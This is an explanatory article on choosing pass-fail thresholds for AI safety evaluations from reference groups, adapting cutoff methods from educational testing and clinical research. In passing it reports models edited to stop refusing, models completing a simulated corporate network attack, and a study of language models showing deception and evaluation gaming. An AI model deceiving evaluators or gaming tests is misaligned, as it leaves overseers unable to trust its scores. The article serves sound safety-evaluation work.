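# Choosing pass-fail thresholds for safety evaluations from reference groups of safe and unsafe systems

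## What does it mean to set a pass-fail threshold from two reference groups?

A safety evaluation is a test that gives an AI system a score for some kind of dangerous or unwanted behaviour. If a language model gives an unsafe response to 14% of the prompts in a test, someone still has to decide whether 14% is good enough. To decide consistently, they need a threshold, the score that separates pass from fail. Educational testers call it a cut score and clinicians call it a cutoff.

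Evaluators can set a pass-fail threshold using systems that people already agree are safe or unsafe. They run the same test on a group of each and put the threshold somewhere between the two sets of scores. The system they want to judge, the candidate, belongs to neither group, and it passes if its score falls on the safe group's side of the threshold. The method is decades older than language models. Examiners have used it to decide who is competent, and psychologists have used it to decide whether a patient has recovered.

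### A worked example

In an invented test, the score is the percentage of prompts that draw an unsafe response, so lower is better. The safe group has a mean (average) of 10 and a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean, of 4. The unsafe group has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the group's mean. So roughly 95% of safe systems score between 2 and 18, and the same share of unsafe systems score between 10 and 50.

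Those ranges overlap from 10 to 18, and the candidate's 14 sits in the middle of the overlap. It is one standard deviation worse than the average safe system and 1.6 standard deviations better than the average unsafe one. Both groups contain systems that score about 14, so no threshold can sort every system correctly. An unsafe system that passes is a false pass, and a safe system that fails is a false fail. With normal distributions, the rates work out like this:

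| Pass if the score is below | Safe systems that fail | Unsafe systems that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 30.9% | 3.6% |
| 14 | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| 18 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 15.9% |

False fails become rarer and false passes more common further down the table. A better test, with less overlap between the groups, would lower both error rates, but moving the threshold lowers one only by raising the other. A threshold of 20, halfway between the two means, is rather lax. It passes about one unsafe system in six while failing almost no safe ones, because the unsafe scores are much more spread out. Some other crossover points are better justified than the midpoint, and the right threshold also depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false fail.

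Medical statistics describes these rates using the terms sensitivity and specificity, whose meanings depend on which outcome counts as "positive". That choice is arbitrary, as *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* notes. Here positive means unsafe, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe systems that fail the test, and specificity is the share of safe systems that pass. At a threshold of 16, sensitivity is 91.9% (100% minus the false-pass rate) and specificity is 93.3% (100% minus the false-fail rate). In papers where "positive" means "passed the safety test", the two terms are swapped.

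A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-fail rate for every possible threshold. Each row of the table is one point on the curve. The threshold of 16 has a false-fail rate of 6.7% and a sensitivity of 91.9%. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe system scores worse than a randomly chosen safe one. In the example it is about 0.97, compared with 0.5 if scores were unrelated to safety.

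It helps to know the area under the ROC curve before choosing a threshold, because some scores do not separate the groups at all. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared safe models with "abliterated" ones, which are models edited to stop refusing requests. A score for "concerning" behaviour separated the groups cleanly at all three model sizes, with an area at or near 1.00. A score for bizarre behaviour had an area of 0.83 at the smallest size, but 0.39 and 0.54 at the other two. These figures are imprecise, with n = 10 per group, and the confidence intervals for the two larger sizes include 0.5. But a score like that has no sensible threshold, whatever level of risk one considers acceptable.

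The last term is the base rate, the share of candidates that are unsafe. It affects the share of passing systems that are unsafe, which is easily confused with the false-pass rate, the share of unsafe systems that pass. At a threshold of 16, the false-pass rate is 8.1%. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, a base rate of 10%, about 8 unsafe systems and 840 safe ones pass, so just under 1% of the systems that pass are unsafe. If 500 are unsafe, about 40 unsafe systems and 467 safe ones pass, and the figure rises to 8% with the same test and threshold. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes the general point that sensitivity and specificity are usually treated as stable for a given test, while the meaning of an individual result depends on how common the condition is.

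Evaluators can't estimate the base rate of unsafe systems from the reference groups. If they test twenty safe systems and twenty unsafe ones, half the systems in the study are unsafe because the evaluators chose those numbers. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* calls the equivalent figure in a medical study artificial, since budget and the availability of patients can determine it.

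### Where the method comes from

In educational testing, this technique is called "contrasting groups". Samuel Livingston and Michael Zieky described it in a 1982 manual, *Passing Scores*, and *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, by Zieky and Perie, reprints the instructions. Judges who know the test takers' abilities classify each person as "qualified" or "unqualified". The examiner then calculates the percentage of people at each score who are qualified, smooths out the fluctuations caused by small samples, and finds the score at which the smoothed percentage is 50%. This is the cut score if passing an unqualified person is as serious an error as failing a qualified one.

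The manual strongly recommends that judges sort people without seeing their test scores. Otherwise the scores influence the labels, and the groups will look well separated partly because the test helped to define them. Likewise, evaluators who call an AI model safe because it did well on the test cannot then use that model to show where safe models score.

Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, traces the idea to a 1976 proposal by Berk, which did not use judges. Berk compared students who had received effective instruction in the material with students who had not, and looked for the score that sorted the most students correctly. This is arguably the closer precedent for the AI version. A model goes into the unsafe group because someone abliterated it, much as a student goes into the "nonmaster" group because nobody taught them the material. The label can be wrong in both cases. Some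 untaught students know the material anyway, and Cizek insists that the group labels need as much scrutiny as the test.

The clinical version began with a complaint about psychotherapy research. Trials reported whether treated patients had changed more than untreated ones, which left open whether anybody had got well. An obesity treatment that takes off two pounds on average can show a large statistical effect if patients vary little, and it is still a trivial result. In 1984 Jacobson, Follette and Revenstorf proposed counting a change as clinically significant if it moved the patient out of the range of the dysfunctional population or into the range of the functional one. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, describe three cutoffs that follow from this, and they carry over directly to the invented test:

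- Cutoff *a* is two standard deviations better than the dysfunctional mean. For the unsafe group that is 30 − 20 = 10.
- Cutoff *b* is the edge of the functional range, two standard deviations worse than the functional mean. For the safe group that is 10 + 8 = 18.
- Cutoff *c* is the point beyond which a score lies closer to the functional mean than to the dysfunctional one, once each distance is measured in that group's own standard deviations. Here it falls between *a* and *b*.

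The candidate with 14% fails under *a* and passes under *b*, even though the candidate and the reference groups are the same in both cases. The verdicts differ because *a* requires a system to be clearly unlike the unsafe systems, while *b* requires it not to be clearly unlike the safe ones. Someone has to pick a standard. Jacobson and Truax prefer *c* when the groups overlap and good data exist for both.

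Clinicians can also check such a cutoff against an outside opinion. *Approaches to denote treatment outcome* used clinicians' global ratings of patients to set cutoffs on a symptom questionnaire for the same patients. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.82 at the first reassessment and 0.89 at the last.

### Thresholds from a harm model

A different approach works backwards from the harm a system could enable, without considering how other systems score. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for cybersecurity. An evaluator first identifies the decision the test will inform, then describes who might do what to whom with the system's help, then identifies the capabilities that would make the critical difference to an attacker, and finally sets the level at which such a capability becomes dangerous. In the paper's running example, a software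 developer attacks critical infrastructure from the inside. One possible threshold is that the AI system can write malicious code that moves through the network with a high probability of evading standard security software.

For the invented test, a harm argument might rest on the assumptions that users will send the system a million harmful requests a year, that it will answer them unsafely as often as it does the test prompts, and that one unsafe answer in 10,000 leads to a serious injury. A score of 14% then means 14 serious injuries a year. If the most anyone will accept is 10, the threshold is 10%, and the candidate fails.

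Unlike the reference groups, this approach comes with a stated reason for the number. But the threshold is only as accurate as the one-in-10,000 figure. If the true figure is one in 20,000, the threshold doubles to 20% and the candidate passes comfortably. Real attempts have the same problem. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the extra harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They describe their parameter values as illustrative priors, and they judge the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a number.

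For the cyber model, the lowest threshold they propose is any reliable success at completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and they say this threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed. They justify it by the record of earlier models. None released before 2026 had completed the whole attack, and then GPT-5.5 did so in 2 out of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 out of 10. Like the reference-group method, this argument relies on how known systems score, but nobody has labelled those systems as a safe or unsafe group.

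Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies state how much risk is too much and use that to help set capability thresholds. They recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

### Thresholds from expert judgement of the test

Experts can also set a threshold by reading the test. In the Angoff method, each judge imagines a test taker who is only just good enough to pass and estimates the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. Each judge's cut score is the sum of these probabilities, and the panel's cut score is the average across judges. A safety panel could similarly estimate how likely a barely acceptable system would be to respond unsafely to each prompt.

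The method is attractive because it needs no reference systems and makes the judges look closely at what the test contains. Its weakness is that the judges have to imagine the test taker. In an example from Cizek, thirteen judges rated ten questions in two rounds, and their individual cut scores still ranged from 63% to 79% correct after the second round. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges may be unable to form a stable picture of a borderline student, though Cizek adds that few researchers had tested that claim. The problem is probably worse for AI, because hardly anyone has as much experience with borderline-safe language models as teachers have with borderline students. Zieky and Perie advise checking the result of any such method against the scores of real test takers.

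### What the groups add, and what they leave out

That check is the main benefit of reference groups. Zieky and Perie call contrasting groups the only standard-setting method that lets its users estimate how often each kind of error will occur. The 10% threshold from the invented harm argument looks reasonable on its own, but it fails half of the safe group, whose mean is 10%. The harm calculation alone would not reveal this conflict, which may mean that the injury estimate is too pessimistic or that the systems everyone has been calling safe are not safe enough.

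The two groups cannot show whether the safe group's level of harm is tolerable. People make that judgment, or overlook it, when they label the group safe. Suppose every system in both groups behaved twice as badly. The safe group would then have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8, and the unsafe group a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. A threshold of 32 would give the same error rates that 16 gives now, 6.7% false fails and 8.1% false passes. The groups would look just as well separated and the ROC curve would be identical, but systems that respond unsafely to 30% of prompts would pass. This happens because the arithmetic depends only on where the groups lie relative to each other.

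The score also does not translate directly into harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviews 210 benchmarks, warns that halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual damage. A percentage of unsafe responses may also pool insults with instructions for making weapons, so two systems can both score 14% with very different mixes of the two. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that such a composite may still rank systems by overall safety, but cannot support claims about one component of it. A candidate that scores like the safe group could therefore still give instructions for making weapons.

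Specialists in educational measurement have largely given up the idea that there is a true boundary to discover. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, describe setting a threshold as translating a policy decision into a point on the score scale. Reference groups can make that translation much better informed, but somebody still has to make the policy decision and defend it on other grounds.

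## Where is the crossover point between the two groups?

Jacobson and Truax illustrate their three cutoffs with an invented questionnaire on which a higher score means better functioning. The dysfunctional group has a mean of 40, the functional group has a mean of 60, and both have a standard deviation of 7.5. Cutoff *a* is two standard deviations above the dysfunctional mean, or 40 + 15 = 55. Cutoff *b* is two standard deviations below the functional mean, or 60 − 15 = 45. Cutoff *c* is 50, halfway between the means. Their imaginary patient scores 32.5 before treatment and 47.5 after it, which counts as recovery under *b* but not under *a* or *c*.

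When both groups have the same standard deviation, the midpoint between their means is a natural threshold. When the standard deviations differ, as in the running example, "the crossover" can mean any of three points. The candidate with 14% passes at all three, but one with 16% or 19% would pass at some and fail at others.

### When to use *a*, *b* or *c*

Cutoffs *a* and *b* each use only one of the groups. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of scores lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and another 2.3% lie more than two below it. So *a* fixes the false-pass rate at 2.3% and *b* fixes the false-fail rate at 2.3%, but in each case the other error rate depends on where the other group lies and can be almost anything. In the running example, half of all safe systems fail under *a* (10), and 11.5% of unsafe systems pass under *b* (18).

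Sometimes only one group is available. Many psychotherapy measures have no norms for people who function well. When those norms are missing, Jacobson and Truax recommend *a* because it is the only cutoff anyone can calculate. Evaluators are in the same position when they have a collection of unsafe models but can't agree on which models are safe.

When data exist for both groups, Jacobson and Truax recommend *c* if the groups overlap and *b* if they don't. To see why, suppose the unsafe group had a mean of 60 instead of 30, with the same standard deviation of 10. Nearly all safe systems would score between 2 and 18, and nearly all unsafe ones between 40 and 80. Cutoff *a* would then be 40, *c* would be 24.3 and *b* would still be 18. A candidate scoring 35 would pass under *a* despite being more than six of the safe group's standard deviations worse than the average safe system, and one scoring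 22 would pass under *c* despite being three worse. Only *b* would fail both candidates, neither of which resembles either group.

This example also shows that *a* and *c* become more lenient when the unsafe group gets worse, even if the safe group stays the same. Jacobson and Truax warn that if each clinical study calculates *a* or *c* from its own patients, the more severely ill those patients are, the easier it is for them to count as recovered. They suggest pooling patients across studies, as Jacobson, Wilson and Tupper did in 1988 with trials of treatments for agoraphobia, so that every study using the same questionnaire can use the same cutoff.

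The recommendations also assume that the norms are good. Jacobson and Truax themselves fell back on cutoff *a* for a marital-satisfaction scale because the norms for the "functional" group included unhappy couples.

The psychotherapy researcher Chris Evans originally reported all three cutoffs in his *Clinically significant change criterion calculator* (1998). In 2024 he replaced it with a version that reports only *c*, and he called the other two "really hopeless criteria". His view is reasonable for overlapping groups, because *a* and *b* each ignore half of the available data. It seems too strong when there is a wide gap between the groups, because *c* can then pass a candidate that looks nothing like a safe system.

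### Deriving *c*

Write M₀ and s₀ for the mean and standard deviation of the safe group, and M₁ and s₁ for those of the unsafe group. Cutoff *c* is the same number of standard deviations from both means. If lower scores are better, that means

(c − M₀) / s₀ = (M₁ − c) / s₁

Multiplying both sides by s₀s₁ gives s₁(c − M₀) = s₀(M₁ − c). Moving the terms that contain *c* to the left and dividing by s₀ + s₁ gives

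c = (s₀M₁ + s₁M₀) / (s₀ + s₁)

For the running example, the crossover point is (4 × 30 + 10 × 10) / 14 = 220/14, or about 15.7. The same formula works for tests where higher scores are better, because both sides of the starting equation change sign.

The formula multiplies each mean by the *other* group's standard deviation, which puts *c* nearer the mean of the group whose scores are closer together. Another way to calculate *c* is to start at the safe mean and move a fraction s₀/(s₀ + s₁) of the way to the unsafe mean. Here that is 4/14 of a 20-point gap, or 5.7 points.

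The distance from *c* to either mean, measured in that group's standard deviations, is the gap between the means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. In the example it is 20/14, or 1.43. In a normal distribution, 7.7% of scores lie more than 1.43 standard deviations above the mean, and the same share lie more than 1.43 below it. The false-fail and false-pass rates at *c* are therefore both 7.7%, so *c* is also the equal-error point. For Jacobson and Truax's invented questionnaire, the distance is 20/15, or 1.33 standard deviations, and both error rates are 9.1%.

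Evans (2019), in *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)*, points out that when both distributions are normal, *c* is the only threshold at which the false-fail and false-pass rates are equal. Raising the threshold always lowers the false-fail rate and raises the false-pass rate, so the two can be equal only once. Any other threshold puts one of the rates above 7.7%, their shared value at *c*. This makes *c* the right choice for anyone who wants to keep the higher of the two error rates as low as possible.

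### Three different crossover points

Jacobson and Truax's paper contains three descriptions of *c*. In words, *c* is the point past which a patient is closer to the functional mean than to the dysfunctional mean. In the formula, the distances are in standard deviations. In their justification, a score past *c* is more likely to have come from the functional group than from the dysfunctional one. Their invented groups have equal standard deviations, so all three descriptions lead to a cutoff of 50. In the running example they lead to three different thresholds:

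| Point | Score | Safe systems that fail | Unsafe systems that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-error point (*c*) | 15.7 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Density crossover | 17.4 | 3.2% | 10.4% |
| Midpoint of the means | 20.0 | 0.6% | 15.9% |

Measuring distance from each mean in points on the scale puts the threshold at the midpoint. A system scoring 18 passes under the midpoint, because it is 8 points from the safe mean and 12 from the unsafe mean. But it fails under *c*, because it is two standard deviations from the safe mean and only 1.2 from the unsafe mean.

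The density crossover is the score at which the two distribution curves have the same height. The height of a normal curve at a score x is proportional to (1/s) · exp(−(x − M)²/2s²), so the crossover has to satisfy

(1/4) · exp(−(x − 10)²/32) = (1/10) · exp(−(x − 30)²/200)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

(x − 10)²/32 − (x − 30)²/200 = ln(10/4) ≈ 0.916

Multiplying by 800 and expanding the squares turns this into an ordinary quadratic:

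21x² − 260x − 1833 = 0

The positive solution is (260 + √221,572)/42, or 17.4. The other solution is −5.0, which is impossible for a percentage, though a second crossing can matter on other scales. When the standard deviations are equal, the x² terms cancel, the logarithm is zero, and the only solution is the midpoint between the two means.

Between them, published studies that cite Jacobson and Truax describe all three points as the Jacobson-Truax cutoff. *Specialized inpatient treatment of adult anorexia nervosa* gives the formula for *c* and calls it a "weighted midpoint", but then explains the result as closer to the functional mean without mentioning standard deviations. *A waitlist-controlled trial of group cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and anxiety*, whose patients had Parkinson's disease, describes taking the midpoint between the general-population and clinical means,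 and calls this "Method C". *Approaches to denote treatment outcome* describes the third cutoff as the point where the two frequency distributions cross.

This confusion matters little when the standard deviations are similar. *Approaches to denote treatment outcome* used a scale on which the general population has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. It assumed a patient mean of 60, which gave a cutoff of 55. The patients' standard deviation at the first assessment was 9.3. With these figures, the density crossover is 54.5, the midpoint is 55.0 and *c* is 55.2, so the choice among them would change the classification of very few patients.

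In the running example, the unsafe group's standard deviation is two and a half times the safe group's, and the choice between the midpoint and *c* matters much more. The midpoint lets through about twice as many unsafe systems as *c* does. A report that describes its threshold as "where the two groups cross" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the formula, or at least the means and standard deviations a reader would need to work out which point it is.

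### Is a score past *c* more likely to come from the safe group?

Jacobson and Truax call *c* the "least arbitrary" of their cutoffs because it is based on the relative likelihood of a score under each distribution. We can check this justification by comparing the heights of the two normal curves at *c*. The height of a normal curve z standard deviations from its mean is a number that depends only on z, divided by the standard deviation. By definition, *c* is the same number of standard deviations from both means, so the heights differ only by the ratio of the standard deviations, here 10/4 = 2.5 in favour of the safe group.

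A score of 15.7 is two and a half times as likely in the safe group as in the unsafe one. A band one point wide around it contains about 3.6% of safe systems and 1.4% of unsafe systems. The two groups have equal shares of their members beyond *c*, but the safe group has a larger share close to *c* because its scores are packed into a narrower range.

Scores don't become more likely for unsafe systems than for safe ones until 17.4. Systems scoring between 15.7 and 17.4 therefore fail under *c* even though their scores are more likely for safe systems. This range contains 4.4% of safe systems and 2.7% of unsafe ones. A score of 16.5, for example, is about 1.7 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one.

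The claim about scores *past* *c* is still true in this example, since every possible score below 15.7 is more likely under the safe group. But its converse is false, because a system on the wrong side of *c* can still look more like a safe system than an unsafe one. If the safe or functional group has the larger standard deviation, the original claim is false too. Suppose the functional group in Jacobson and Truax's questionnaire had a standard deviation of 15 instead of 7.5. Cutoff *c* would drop to 46.7, and their imaginary patient, who scored 47.5 after treatment, would count as recovered. Yet that score would be 1.7 times as likely in the dysfunctional group as in the functional group.

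The likelihood argument supports the density crossover, and it supports *c* only when the standard deviations are equal. The reason to use *c* is that it equalises the error rates, which is a different goal. Neither point gives the probability that a particular candidate is safe, because that also depends on the base rate.

Whether *c* is stricter or more lenient than the density crossover depends on which group's scores are more spread out. It is stricter in the running example because the unsafe scores are more spread out. If the unsafe scores were tightly clustered and the safe scores varied, *c* would be more lenient.

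### Youden's index

Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950, is a common way of choosing a threshold from a ROC curve. For any threshold,

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J therefore also equals 1 minus the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates. It is 1 if the threshold sorts every system correctly and 0 if unsafe systems are as likely to fail as safe ones. The usual recommendation is to pick the threshold with the highest J. In the running example, J is 0.85 at the equal-error point, 0.86 at the density crossover and 0.84 at the midpoint.

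The density crossover gives the highest J because raising the threshold increases J wherever the safe curve is higher than the unsafe curve. For example, raising it from 15.7 to 15.8 passes about another 0.36% of safe systems and only about another 0.14% of unsafe ones, so J rises. J keeps rising until the curves meet at 17.4. Raising the threshold further, to the midpoint, passes another 2.6% of safe systems but another 5.5% of unsafe ones, so J falls.

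de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection under Scale Mixtures of Skew-Normal*, give the same argument in calculus. Let F₀(t) and F₁(t) be the shares of the safe and unsafe groups that score below a threshold t. Then J(t) = F₀(t) − F₁(t). Its derivative is f₀(t) − f₁(t), the difference between the heights of the two curves, and at a maximum this must be zero.

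On an ROC plot, J is the vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal line that represents a useless test. The slope of the curve at any threshold is f₁/f₀, the height of the unsafe distribution divided by the height of the safe one. At the density crossover the slope is 1, so the curve is parallel to the diagonal and J is greatest. At *c* the slope is 0.4, the safe standard deviation divided by the unsafe one.

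Maximising J minimises the sum of the two error rates. This is the right goal only if a percentage point of false passes matters as much as a percentage point of false fails. De Paula and colleagues point out that this weighting implicitly assumes that both errors are equally harmful and that the two groups are equally common, which they describe as often unrealistic.

Youden's index also doesn't require fitting normal curves. Evaluators can try every possible threshold on the reference systems' actual scores, count the errors in each group and keep the threshold with the highest J. This is crude when there are few systems. With ten in each group, J can only change in steps of 0.1, so several thresholds may tie. If the two groups' scores don't overlap at all, every threshold in the gap between them has a J of 1, as with the earlier example of a score that cleanly separated ten safe models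 from ten abliterated ones. A J of 1 shows that such a test works well on the reference systems, but evaluators can't use it to choose a threshold within the gap.

### The contrasting-groups procedure

Medical educators routinely use the density crossover as a pass mark. Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi (2018), in *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*, describe the procedure for tests of surgical skill:

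1. Give the test to a group of novices, who should not pass, and a group of experienced practitioners, who all should.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores, and draw the corresponding normal curves.
3. Set the pass mark at the score where the curves intersect.
4. Work out the expected errors from the curves. The area of the novices' curve on the passing side is the expected share of novices who pass, and the area of the experts' curve on the failing side is the expected share of experts who fail.
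5. Count how many novices actually passed and how many experts actually failed, and report these observed errors next to the expected ones.

Jørgensen and colleagues use the example of a study by Nerup and colleagues, in which 11 trainees and 10 experienced endoscopists performed a colonoscopy on a realistic model of the colon. An automated tool scored them, and higher scores were better. On one of the two cases, the mean score was 93.1 for the trainees (standard deviation 73.4) and 459.7 for the experienced group (standard deviation 147.5). The pass mark was 235. Jørgensen and colleagues calculate from the curves that 2.7% of the trainees would be expected to pass and 6.4% of the experienced group to fail. In fact, one trainee passed (9.1%) and no one in the experienced group failed.

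The means and standard deviations confirm that the study used the density crossover. Solving the quadratic for these groups gives 234.7, in line with the published pass mark, whereas *c* would be 214.9 and the midpoint 276.4. The competent group's scores vary more, so *c* is more lenient than the density crossover. A trainee scoring 225 would pass under *c*, although that score is about 1.4 times as likely for a trainee as for an expert.

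Another study in Jørgensen and colleagues' table has the opposite pattern. Ten novices had a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 32, and ten experts had a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of only 10. The curves intersect at 58, where 19.1% of novices should pass but only 3.6% of experts should fail. The equal-error point would have been 65, with both rates at about 14%. Minimising the total error in this case means accepting a false-pass rate five times the false-fail rate, which an examiner worried about incompetent surgeons might well reject. None of the ten novices actually passed, which makes the test look better than the curves suggest. (A standard deviation larger than the mean is also a hint that the novices' scores may not be normal.)

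Comparing expected with observed errors can also expose mistakes in the data. In a third study, with a virtual-reality simulator, 15 trainees had a mean score of 7.2 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the pass mark was 15.5. One trainee passed, although the expected share was 0.0%. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to outliers. But if the mean and standard deviation describe those same 15 scores, outliers can't explain it, because no score in a group of 15 can be more than about 3.6 standard deviations from the group's mean, and a score of 15.5 would be 7.5 away. The reported standard deviation may actually be a standard error, which is smaller, or the figures may describe different sets of attempts. Either way, a pass mark calculated from them would be unreliable.

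Groups of different sizes create another problem. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards for Clinical* (Tappan, Freeland and colleagues, 2025), faculty members watched 85 physical therapy students help a simulated patient move in bed. They scored each student on a 48-item checklist and then gave an overall verdict. They passed 73 students and failed 12, and the two groups' score distributions intersected at 83.3% of the checklist.

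When the groups differ this much in size, the crossover point depends on whether the curves show the number of systems at each score or the share of each group at each score. Suppose the running example had 73 safe systems and 12 unsafe ones. Plotting numbers instead of shares would raise the safe group's curve relative to the unsafe group's at every score, moving the intersection from 17.4 to 20.1. The false-pass rate would rise from 10.4% to 16.2% only because the evaluators had found more safe systems to test. The rule in Livingston and Zieky's manual, which sets the cut score where half of the test takers are qualified, also uses numbers of people, so its result depends on group sizes too.

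Plotting the curves as raw counts can make sense for a class of students, if future classes are likely to have a similar proportion of weak students. It makes no sense for AI reference groups, because the evaluators chose the group sizes. Evaluators should scale both curves to the same total area, and account for the base rate of unsafe systems separately if they have a credible estimate of it.

Tappan and colleagues also applied their pass mark to an earlier class of 92 students. At 83.3%, 71.7% of the class would have passed, compared with 98.9% at the 67.8% mark set by an Angoff panel. Part of the difference between the marks may come from what faculty members considered when they judged the students. Scores on the 14 items that the panel considered essential for patient safety strongly predicted whether a student got an overall pass. After controlling for those items, the total score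 was no longer a statistically significant predictor. The two groups also overlapped less on the safety items than on the total score. So the total score, on which the groups intersected at 83.3%, only partly matched the judgement behind the labels, and a threshold on the safety items would probably have matched it better.

Changing how people or systems are labelled can shift the crossover even when every score stays the same. Rostoker, Guillois and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, studied 40 learners practising a procedure that delivers medication to newborns' lungs through a thin catheter. They first defined the experienced group as the 6 learners who had done the procedure more than five times, and the curves intersected at 33 out of 50. When they redefined it as the 17 learners who had done more than ten intubations,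 a related skill, the intersection dropped to 31. A learner scoring 32 would pass only under the second definition. Rostoker and colleagues instead recommended 35, the mark set by an Angoff panel, reasoning that a higher standard was likely to be safer for patients.

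## What must be true of the two distributions?

The formulas for *c* and the density crossover need only four numbers, the mean and standard deviation of each group. Those numbers can stand in for two whole distributions only under some assumptions:

- Each group's scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the threshold may still be reasonable, but error rates far from the crossover can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.
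- Each group has a single peak. If the unsafe group mixes two kinds of system, most systems of one kind may pass.
- Evaluators know the true standard deviations. If one of them is wrong, the threshold moves, and a single odd model can be enough to move it.
- A higher score always makes it more likely that a system is unsafe. If this fails, no single threshold is the best possible rule.

Evans warns in *Criteria for "Clinically Significant Change" (CSC)* that the mathematics behind *c* will break down for "markedly non-Gaussian distributions, i.e. the real world" (Gaussian means normal). This warning is too pessimistic about the threshold itself but roughly right about the tails.

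### When the scores aren't normal

Suppose the safe group's scores follow a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the scores are normal. Log-normal scores can't fall below zero, and they have a long tail to the right. If we keep the mean at 10 and the standard deviation at 4, the false-fail rates change like this:

| Pass if the score is below | False fails, normal | False fails, log-normal |
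| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| 15.7 (*c*) | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| 18 | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 22 | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 26 | 0.003% | 0.38% |

At *c*, the new shape adds about one false fail per hundred safe systems. At 22, three standard deviations above the mean, the true rate is more than nine times what the normal curve predicts, and at 26 it is more than a hundred times.

This matters to anyone who wants a very low error rate. An evaluator who accepts only about one false fail in 750 and assumes normal scores would set the threshold at 22. If the scores are log-normal, the threshold has to be 29.5 to achieve that rate, and it would pass nearly half of the unsafe group.

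The unsafe group's shape matters too. If its scores were also log-normal, with the same mean of 30 and standard deviation of 10, the false-pass rate at 15.7 would be 3.4% instead of 7.7%, because the shorter tail would be on the threshold's side. A long tail on that side could raise the rate. Without any assumption about shape, the mean and standard deviation guarantee very little, since as many as 10% of a group's scores can lie three or more standard deviations above its mean.

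Violation rates, such as the percentage of unsafe responses in the running example, are unlikely to be normally distributed. They can't be negative, but normal curves extend below zero. This is harmless in the running example, where the safe group's curve puts only 0.6% of systems below zero. For a safer group with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, the curve would put a quarter of the systems there. Scores also pile up at zero. A system that responds unsafely to 0.5% of prompts in the long run has a 37% chance of having no violations on a 200-prompt test, so it will often tie with much safer systems.

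Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, found a pile like this in the scores of individual responses. They gave 11 language models 1,052 scenarios designed to elicit deception, evaluation gaming and similar behaviour. Another model checked each response against a list of warning signs, and the score was the weighted share of signs present. The best model, glm-5, showed no warning signs in 74% of scenarios, and even the worst, Qwen3-235B-A22B, showed none in 26%.

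Psychological questionnaires have the same problem. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020), who introduce *cutpointr*, a software package for choosing thresholds, use data from 532 people who answered questions about suicidal thoughts. The 496 who had never attempted suicide had a mean score of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and at least three quarters of them scored 0. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would put a third of them below zero. At least one of them scored 10, which is 6.6 standard deviations above the mean and practically impossible under that curve.

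Yet the formula for *c* works fairly well on these data. It gives 2.15, so it would flag people who score 3 or more. The software tested every possible threshold and selected a score of 2 or more, so the two methods differ only for people who score exactly 2.

### Mixed groups and misleading standard deviations

The second assumption can fail without changing any of the four numbers. Suppose 80% of unsafe systems are blatant, with a mean score of 34, and 20% are subtle, with a mean score of 14, and that each kind has a standard deviation of 6. The unsafe group still has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, so *c* is still 15.7. But 61% of the subtle systems pass, and the overall false-pass rate is 12.3% instead of 7.7%. A plot of the unsafe group's scores could reveal the two clusters. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much, because the subtle systems score almost as well as the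 safe ones.

Standard deviations are also very sensitive to extreme scores. If 19 safe systems have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, adding one that scores 40, perhaps because someone mislabelled it or a test run went wrong, raises the group's mean to 11.5 and its standard deviation to 7.8. This moves *c* from 15.7 to 19.6 and roughly doubles the false-pass rate, to 15%. With few reference systems, the estimates will be somewhat inaccurate even if every score is sound.

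### The second crossing

The last assumption is that danger rises steadily with the score. Danger here is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the unsafe curve divided by the height of the safe curve at a given score. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, which is about the scores banks use to predict which borrowers will default, states that a single cutoff is optimal if and only if this ratio either always rises or always falls as the score increases.

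Two normal curves with different standard deviations never satisfy this condition. The wider curve is higher at both extremes, so the curves must meet twice. In the running example, they meet at −5.0 and 17.4. The problem also shows up in the ROC curve. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that the ROC curve of two normal distributions bends the same way throughout only if their standard deviations are equal. Otherwise, it has a "hook" near one corner, where the test does worse than chance.

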